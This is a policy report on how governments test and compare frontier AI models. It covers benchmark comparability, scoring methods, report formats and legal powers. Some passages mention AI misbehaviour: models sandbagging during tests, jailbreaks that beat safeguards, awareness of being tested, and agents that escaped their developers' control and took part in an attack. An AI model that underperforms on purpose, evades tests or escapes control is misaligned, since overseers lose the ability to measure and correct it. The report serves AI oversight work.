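Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This would help governments that have no testers of their own, but it could make matching results seem like stronger evidence than they are. If five countries use British staff, software and tasks, their scores will match even when the method is wrong, so at least some institutes need to build their own harnesses and tasks.

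Getting countries to agree is politically difficult. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all G20 members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, although they differed widely on oversight and safety. This approach need not rule out independent checks, because existing institutes could carry them out. The Greek news site Enikos, retelling a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

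Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its institute will therefore keep relying on the consent of developers and the US government for every model it tests before release.

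## Comparing models from different developers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published scores on it, and readers often compare these scores to see which company is ahead. But the companies ran the test differently, and Anthropic changed its own method several times:

| Model | Tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
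| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 runs |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool, average of 10 runs |

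The number of runs affects only how precise a score is, but the other differences can change the score itself. Suppose a model solves 380 of the 500 tasks, or 76%. If the developer leaves out 23 tasks that the model fails, the score rises to 80%. If it leaves out 23 that the model solves, the score falls to 75%. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless they come from a named source.)

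Other benchmarks have the same problem. On AIME, an American maths competition for school students, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and scored the most common answer. It used eight answers for o3. For GPT-5, it added tools and seems to have stopped using the most common answer. A footnote warned readers not to directly compare results with and without tools.

A government can avoid most problems in comparing models from different developers by testing every model itself with one written method, and by retesting a few older models whenever the method changes. It still has to decide what equal treatment means, because models work best with different harnesses and cost different amounts to run.

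### One harness for all, or the best for each

An assessor who tests two models in the same harness knows that the surrounding software did not cause any gap between them. CAISI (2026) used the same harness to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with American models. It ran the agent tests in Inspect's built-in agent, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result.

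Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that developers train their models to work in particular harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so testing every model in the same simple harness can hide much of a model's ability. They point out that benchmarks run this way suggest models cannot yet move an application to another programming language, although Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, has already moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change. The prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 5–10% lower on maths without the prompt its developer recommends, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

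If each model gets its best harness instead, the score also reflects how much work went into the harness. The assessor can report both results, and can learn more by trying each model in the other developer's harness:

| | Common harness | Developer A's harness | Developer B's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 60% | 57% |
| Model B | 48% | 54% | 66% |

Model A leads by 4 points in the common harness, but model B leads by 6 when each uses its own. Compared with the common harness, B's harness raises A's score by 5 points and B's by 18. Part of B's lead therefore comes from software that would help either model, and B probably gains more because its developer trained it in that harness. To judge how dangerous each model is, the assessor should use the highest scores, 60% for A and 66% for B, since an attacker can pick whichever available harness works best. Which model is more capable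 depends on the harness, and readers would miss this if the report printed only one column of scores.

With five developers, the full table would have 30 combinations. The assessor could run all of them on a small sample of tasks, then run the remaining tasks with only the common harness and each model's best harness.

### What counts as an equal budget

Giving each model the same number of tokens is the simplest rule, but models split text into tokens differently, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. CAISI therefore counts weighted tokens. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, new or reread, counts at a further 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones, with a total input of 10 million, uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, just within the 500,000 that CAISI allowed per task on SWE-bench Verified. Such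 limits favour models that work quickly over models that keep improving with longer effort, as AISI found newer models do.

Giving each model the same budget in dollars comes closer to the limit an attacker faces. At the prices CAISI used, $100 buys about 29 million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 22 million from GPT-5.4 mini. Price gaps can be much larger. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports a research firm's finding that DeepSeek's V4-Flash is more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Claude Fable 5. But developers set their own prices and can change them overnight.

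CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This method does not reward a model for giving up early, but it excludes the hardest tasks, which only one of the models can solve.

Giving each model equal time makes sense when the threat being tested has a deadline, such as having to break in before defenders respond, but results then depend on how fast the developer's servers are. Giving each model equal expert hours means that staff spend as long adapting prompts and tools for one model as for another. This is the fairest rule for the assessor's own work, though staff get more done in an hour with a model they already know well. The assessor should log the hours so that a developer can check them.

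The assessor should use the threat model to decide which budget counts for a release decision. For the hospital gang, it is money. For a general comparison, the assessor should plot each model's score against both tokens and cost, because the ranking may reverse as the budget grows. A single score can mislead even when the developer states the setting. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the benchmark scores for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, were all measured at maximum effort, where it typically uses far more tokens than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do in similar tests.

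### Putting different tests on one scale

Assessors have to replace tasks that leak or become too easy, so they need a way to compare models that took different tests. If one model solves 60% of last year's tasks and another solves 50% of this year's harder ones, the percentages don't show which is more capable.

Item response theory (IRT) comes from research on exams, where students may sit different papers. The one-parameter version, which CAISI uses, has the same formula as the simple mixed model for generalised accuracy. With θ for a model's ability and δ for a task's difficulty, the chance that the model solves the task is:

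p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here the analyst wants each task's difficulty as well as each model's ability.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. If an analyst fits two test sets separately, a score of 1.0 on one may therefore mean something different from 1.0 on the other. Anchor tasks, which appear in both sets, link the two scales:

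1. On the old scale, the anchor tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2.
2. On the new scale, the same tasks have an average difficulty of −0.4. The tasks have not changed, so the new scale must read 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6 lower.
3. The analyst adds 0.6 to every score on the new scale. A model at 1.0 on the new scale stands at 1.6 on the old one.

Suppose an earlier model scored 1.3 on the old scale. Without the anchors, the new model's score of 1.0 would make it look weaker, but it is 0.3 units stronger. On a task that the earlier model solves half the time, the new one would succeed about 57% of the time.

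The correction is itself uncertain. With ten anchor tasks, if the shift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction's standard error is 0.5/√10, or 0.16, and its 95% interval extends about 0.36 either side. That is too wide to establish a lead of 0.3, even before adding the uncertainty in the two models' scores. Forty anchor tasks would narrow the interval to about 0.16 either side.

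Anchor tasks also have to stay secret. If two of the ten leaked into training data and now each look 1.5 units easier, the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale would be −0.7 instead of −0.4. The analyst would then place the new model at 1.9 instead of 1.6. To catch this, the analyst can check the shift for each anchor and investigate any that moved much more than the rest. The harness and budget for the anchors must also stay the same, because better tools would make the tasks look easier.

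Another way to link tests is to fit all the models and benchmarks together, using benchmarks that both older and newer models took as the link. The research group Epoch AI does this in its capabilities index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. CAISI keeps older sets such as Cybench in its calculation for the same reason. Estimates from few tasks are less certain, however. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a wider interval than other models because its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

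The one-parameter formula assumes all tasks draw on one ability. If a model is excellent at maths and poor at hacking, a single score describes neither well, so the assessor should fit the formula to each risk area separately.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI has published the most detailed government comparisons of this kind. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

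For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 2026, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and gave each subject equal weight. It fitted the IRT model to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. These are the scores on seven of the nine:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (flag exercises) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
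| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (school maths) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall IRT score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

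CAISI strengthened its method by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results and by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that its copy of the model worked properly. But Brand and Lambert point out that the first three rows explain the large gap in overall scores. CAISI ran only part of the first test on DeepSeek's model, the second is private, and CAISI scored the third differently from the public leaderboard.

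The table supports them, although there is a good reason for the pattern. The maths and GPQA tests are close to saturated, while PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are not public, which makes them harder to train on. The bigger problem is that CAISI's uncertainty of ±28 points for V4 Pro does not include the effect of choosing different benchmarks, which could well be much larger.

Other estimates of the gap range from three to ten months. DeepSeek itself puts it at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Using Epoch AI's index, Brand and Lambert estimate three to seven months for open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that developers of open models train on public tests or similar tasks. But it warns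 that companies hosting open models sometimes run slightly faulty copies, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

The trend also depends on the test. CAISI's results for V4 Pro showed the overall gap widening. But on cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A statement that one country is "eight months behind" therefore needs to specify the tests, the models and the date.

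The American government also has an interest in the results. When CAISI published its first comparison, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI publishes enough of its method for critics to find weak points. Having an institute in another country run the same comparison separately would help. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, so their work did not produce two independent results. Their report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks. Two weeks earlier, CAISI alone had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

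### Equal scores and unequal risk

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had similar cyber ability. Their risks differ because GLM-5.2's weights are public, while Anthropic keeps control of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten attack-writing tasks in one test.

CAISI switched off the filters around the leading American models for its capability tests, so those tests could not show this difference. A comparison should therefore show capability, safeguards and form of release side by side, without combining them into a single ranking.

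A weaker model can be the more urgent concern. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a persistent gang would not need the best model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot planned to release the weights within days. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these findings apply mainly to small, poorly protected companies.

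Developers also differ in what they promise to do about a given result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall.

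All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Two companies whose models get the same cyber score could therefore both be following their policies even if one delayed its release and the other did nothing. Several policies also measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standards could give the others a reason to lower theirs.

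These scores involve judgement, and they describe what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and a policy with few commitments is easy to follow. A government comparison should apply the same threshold to every developer and report separately whether each kept its own promises.

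### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow the tests. This showed that direct competitors could cooperate on testing without a government organising it.

How models rank can depend on how a test scores wrong answers. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. Suppose one model declines 70 out of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 10 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If only correct answers count, the second model wins by 45 to 20. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the first wins by 10 to 0. The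 method has to set the penalty before anyone sees the results, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

When developers test each other's models, they design the tests around failures they have seen in their own. This can make a competitor's model look worse, because the developer may have trained its own models to avoid those failures, or better, because the developer may know little about how the competitor's model fails. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result. Such testing is therefore more useful as a source of tests to run on every model than as a substitute for a neutral assessor.

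### Perplexity as a common yardstick

An assessor could compare models by how well they predict text rather than by the tasks they solve. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The measurement uses the base model, which has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

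If the model gives the correct next token a probability p at each of N positions in a text, then:

loss = −(sum of ln p) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

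Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits, and none would cross the first limit until its ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up. The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to check compliance.

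Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A central problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

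Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how large this gap in coverage is. It estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

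Kaplan also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. This would be the easiest problem to fix. A government could write a secret text and run every base model on it, but it would have to measure loss per character, because models split text into different tokens. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another splits them into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.05. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per character (0.210 compared with 0.225), so it predicted the text better.

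Even a perfect measurement of loss could not show whether a model can attack a hospital or whether its safeguards work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures, which seems right. In a pre-release method, it would work best alongside training compute as a trigger for notifying the assessor, because loss captures some improvements in training efficiency that compute misses.

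### Dated ratings, as for cars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests the safety of new cars and awards up to five stars, has published ratings since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They attacked the programme at first, claiming that its tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

Euro NCAP regularly makes its tests harder, and each rating carries the year of the test. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mainly because the tests had changed much more than the car. Buyers can use the ratings to compare similar cars tested under the same rules, but not a small car with a large one or a rating from 2005 with one from 2017.

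An AI testing method could copy this by printing the test's version and conditions next to every score. An entry might read, "Hospital network test, 2027 version: 52% with the common harness, 66% with the developer's, up to 20 million tokens per attempt, safeguards off". Anyone who quoted the score would have to quote the version too. Scores from different versions would be comparable only if the assessor had linked them with anchor tasks and published the uncertainty of the link.

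A single star rating would suit AI models less well than cars. An average can hide a low score in one area, so Euro NCAP requires a minimum score in each area for a given number of stars. An AI method would need the same rule for each risk. An AI rating could also go out of date sooner, because a developer can alter a model's safeguards in an afternoon, while a car changes little in the years it keeps its rating.

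Ranking models may also give developers a commercial incentive to make them more dangerous. Unlike a car's star rating, which rises with safety, a score on a cyber capability test rises with danger, and many customers would pay more for a higher-scoring model. If a government ranked models by hacking ability, the top developer could advertise the result. A government that wants competition to improve safety should therefore rank models only by the strength of their safeguards, and report whether their capability is below a fixed threshold, above it or unresolved.

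## Reporting results and acting on them

A minister may not know what to do with a score, even if it is accurate and reported with its version and conditions. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, says a useful result requires information about exactly what the evaluators did, context that explains what the result implies, and "actionability", meaning that somebody has a rule for responding to it. Many published evaluations lack all three, and some leave out the model version.

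### What the report contains

For the hospital test, the main page of a report might look like this. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless they come from a named source.)

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Starting from an ordinary employee's login, how often does the model reach the records server? |
| Model version | Release candidate of 3 March, helpful-only version, hash of the weights on file |
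| Access | Raw reasoning, token probabilities and fine-tuning for 20 business days. No activations or training data |
| Tests | Ten private simulated networks, registered before the model arrived |
| Settings | Common harness, no internet, 20 attempts per network at up to 20 million tokens each |
| Result | 110 of 200 attempts (55%), 95% interval 32% to 78%. Best model already on sale: 10 of 200 (5%) |
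| Against the threshold of 50% | Unresolved when testing time ran out, so the model counts as above it |
| Known gaps | No defenders watched the networks. Nobody looked for unvoiced awareness of the test |
| What the result does not show | Whether the public version's safeguards would stop the gang, whether the model could obtain the first login, or how later versions will behave |
| Recommendation | Delay the public release while hospitals, banks and software companies get early access |

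The limits belong on the same page as the score, because readers who quote the score may never open an appendix.

A report usually makes several claims, and some have much better evidence than others. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way to handle this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in an inventory. For each one they would state which version they tested, in what environment, with which components running, and what uncertainty remains. They would also assign the claim to a tier:

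| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background only, and never "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

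The proposal responds to the problem that the most consequential safety claims often have the least available evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index on which developers scored an average of 40 out of 100.

The rule for restricted claims is the most useful part for a government. If it applied to the classified American cyber tests, officials could not tell the public that a model was below the secret threshold unless an independent reviewer had examined the evidence. But a government should apply the rule only to reassuring claims. If a restricted test suggests that a model can help make a pathogen, officials should act at once and have a reviewer check the evidence afterwards.

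The proposal also includes a made-up example in which a panel is too lenient for a release decision. The panel accepts the claim that a model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts, and asks only for caveats. But the AI grader had disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a sample, and nobody had given the model an agent harness or checked whether it was aware of being tested. Any of these gaps could hide a dangerous ability, so a government assessor should call the result unresolved.

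The panels would have five to seven members and spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper. At that rate, reviewing 12 full assessments a year would take 480 to 720 hours, which even a small institute could probably manage.

### Who reads what

| Reader | What they receive | What the assessor withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Question, method, scores with uncertainty, gaps, recommendation and declared interests | Secret tasks, working attacks and trade secrets |
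| The developer | The public version, plus details of the attacks that beat its safeguards | Tasks and some attacks that the assessor will use again |
| Partner institutes abroad | Tasks, harness and transcripts, under the agreed sharing rules | Intelligence about attackers, unless a separate agreement covers it |
| Officials with clearance | The full report, including the intelligence behind the threat model | Nothing relevant to the decision |

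Release day is a sensible date to publish the public version of the report, since publishing earlier could reveal the developer's commercial plans. But a developer might never release the model and still let its staff use it for a year, so the method should also set a deadline for publishing, perhaps six months after testing ends. If the tests uncover a flaw in real software, the details can wait until the software's maker has fixed it.

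The four versions must also state the same conclusion. An inspector with clearance can compare them and confirm in the public version that its conclusion follows from the full evidence. The public version should mark and explain each omission. Even relatively open releases fall short of this today. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and a separate evaluation by AISI. But key sections of the risk report remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

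### Correcting errors without a veto

A developer's right to comment on the draft can become a veto if the discussion has no fixed end. There is no agreed procedure for a government assessment, but this one would take at most 13 working days:

1. The assessor sends the developer a draft with the evidence for each finding. The developer has five working days to list factual errors, with its own evidence.
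2. In the same reply, the developer confirms that it knows of no error that made the model look safer than it is.
3. The assessor accepts or rejects each point in writing within three working days.
4. The developer may appeal once, on questions of fact, to a reviewer who took no part in the assessment. The reviewer decides within five working days.
5. The assessor publishes on the planned date, prints the developer's reply beside the findings, and marks any finding still under appeal.

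Any recommended delay stays in place during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could appeal just to launch on schedule. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly allow authors one extra round of rebuttal, limited to the choice of tier.

### When assessors disagree

Suppose five members of a team think a low score reflects real inability, and two think the model was sandbagging. A report that gives only the majority's view would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues want their panels to issue a statement that records caveats and recusals, but do not provide for a minority opinion.

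A government method could let any team member attach a short dissent that cites evidence and names a test that would settle the disagreement. The head of the institute could reply to the dissent but not remove it. Members could sign by role instead of by name, as in the NeurIPS proposal, so that dissenting would not keep them from getting a later job.

A dissent should not overturn the registered decision rule, or one stubborn member could block any release. But if a dissent casts doubt on the test itself, for example by claiming that the model sandbagged, the independent reviewer should decide whether a reassuring result still counts. If the reviewer cannot rule out the problem, the result becomes unresolved.

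### Retesting after a fix

A developer that strengthens its safeguards after a bad result should get a new test, but by then it knows some of the attacks. Suppose 12 of 60 attacks succeed in the first test. The assessor describes six of the 12 to the developer and keeps the other six secret. After the fix, none of the six disclosed attacks works, but four of the secret ones still do. The developer has probably blocked particular prompts without removing the weakness behind them.

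The retest should also include new attacks, and some harmless requests in case the developer fixed the problem by making the model refuse too much. If the developer tried to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, the assessor should check whether a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Each retest gives a model another chance to pass by luck. If a model that is over the threshold has a 10% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of three is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The assessor should therefore retest only after a documented change, divide the permitted risk of error between the planned tests, and keep the first result in the report.

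### Withdrawing a faulty result

Some errors will be discovered only after publication. The assessor should then mark the result as under review within a day and notify everyone who received any version of the report, so it needs to keep a list of recipients. It should issue a correction if the conclusion still holds and withdraw the result if it does not. The old version should stay available, clearly marked, so that readers can see what changed.

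Suppose staff discover that two of the ten networks in the hospital test contained a leftover password. The model had succeeded in 37 of its 40 attempts on those two. Without those networks, its score falls from 55% to 46% (73 of 160), with an interval of roughly 21% to 70%. The result is still unresolved, so the assessor issues a correction and repeats the attempts on repaired networks. If the new interval lay entirely below 50%, the assessor would withdraw the original finding and the government would end the delay.

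The same procedure must also apply when a faulty harness made a released model look harmless. In that case, the government should reopen its decision.

### Findings, ratings and delays

When testers publish a finding, developers, customers and other agencies decide how to respond. Publishing requires no new law, and it can still change what a company does. For example, when US government testers found two ways around Anthropic's safeguards, the company fixed both. But developers can ignore findings, and officials can stop publishing them.

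A graded rating is easier for a hospital or an insurer to use, because either can require a certain grade. But it also hides more detail, and developers will work towards whatever earns the grade. No government seems to issue such ratings for frontier models. Like rankings, graded ratings would suit safeguards better than capabilities.

Only a pass-or-fail result that can delay a release protects people from a developer determined to launch. This kind of result requires legal authority, a defensible threshold and a route of appeal, and an error does more damage than it would in a purely advisory result. A law can let the government delay models above a threshold without requiring it to certify the rest as safe.

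The force of a pre-release testing requirement depends on what happens when the assessor runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed American framework that would require testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could launch if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If an unfinished assessment delayed the launch, the developer would have a reason to provide working access promptly, but an understaffed assessor could hold up harmless models. A fair version would extend the deadline automatically when the developer was at fault, but only once and for a fixed period when the assessor was.

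It makes sense to publish findings from every full assessment and reserve mandatory delays for a few severe threats, especially when a developer plans to publish the weights.

### The legal force behind each outcome

| Jurisdiction | Must an independent assessor test before release? | Can the government restrict a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Not under the June order, but export controls have had this effect | None under the order |
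| United Kingdom | No | Its testing institute has no such power | None for refusing a test |
| European Union | Not in every case | Yes, although developers need no approval before release | 3% of yearly sales |
| California | No | Not under SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

Tech Policy Press reported that some American officials had publicly compared the planned federal oversight of AI to the FDA, the agency that approves medicines. Trump's order then ruled out mandatory licensing, and the testing framework it created remains unpublished. The government has still delayed or narrowed releases through export controls and requests to developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill now before Congress, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Two other proposals would also let a new regulator in the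 Commerce Department block dangerous models. The White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the auditors will have a conflict of interest.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules that include evaluation before release. A large developer may prefer one predictable rule to a series of unpredictable requests, and it can afford compliance costs that a smaller competitor cannot.

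The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating a model itself, restricting the model's availability in the EU and fining its developer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of the two companies in December or January over their escaped AI agents. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.

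The case may depend on an exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, the EU would have strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones before release, when testing can do the most good.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also requires them to report serious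 safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. But a developer can comply without any outside evaluation if it discloses that there was none.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier bill would have required annual independent audits, which legislators left out of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a campaign group, warned that without verification the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. It concedes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluation. So far, the state has done much more to set up company disclosure than government verification.

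A second bill, SB 813, may help. It has passed California's legislature and requires the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The outcome matters beyond California because New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The maximum fines also differ greatly. A developer with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change that company's launch date.

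### Whether evaluation regimes do harm

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think safety testing does more harm than good. They argue that a test for dangerous abilities is of little use unless somebody must act on the result. As far as they know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. They also say evaluation attracts money and talented people that could have gone to the effort to win binding rules.

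They also object that evaluation reverses the burden of proof. The critics argue that experts' warnings about human extinction should oblige developers to prove their work is safe, but developers may now continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Finally, they consider evaluators too dependent on the companies, because developers decide who gets access, when and on what terms, and staff move between evaluators and developers. If evaluators stay quiet about the largest risks, politicians may take their silence as reassurance.

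Defenders reply that laws are easier to pass when a working method of enforcement already exists, since legislators then only need to make cooperation compulsory. They add that Europe, California, New York and other places now have AI laws, and that evaluators helped bring some of them about. They compare this with American medicines law, which gained strict approval rules in 1962, after decades of weaker regulation and a public scandal. They defend hiring evaluators from the AI industry by pointing out that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. Critics answer that shared careers and friendships are still evidence of shared views, even if they prove nothing about a particular decision.

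Manheim defends imperfect tests on different grounds, arguing that policymakers will make decisions about AI whether or not anyone measures it, and that they can learn something from even a poor evaluation if they understand its limits. For example, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gave small companies a warning about a model whose release neither government controlled. But Manheim also accepts that information has no value, in a formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions, which concedes much of the critics' first argument.

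That argument is partly out of date. The Commission can now restrict a model, and the US government interrupted access to two of Anthropic's in June. But the Commission has not yet used its power, and the US intervention relied on export law, with no published threshold that other developers could use to predict the next one. Governments have still not committed to stopping a model when a test gives a stated result.

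The evidence for dependence is stronger. Britain lost access to Mythos for 17 days because of a decision in Washington. METR's inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web, and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR still published a detailed report, so dependence does not always stop an assessor from reporting its findings. But it could do that work only because OpenAI agreed. Staff have also moved to AI companies. One of Ziosi's co-writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the same report has joined OpenAI.

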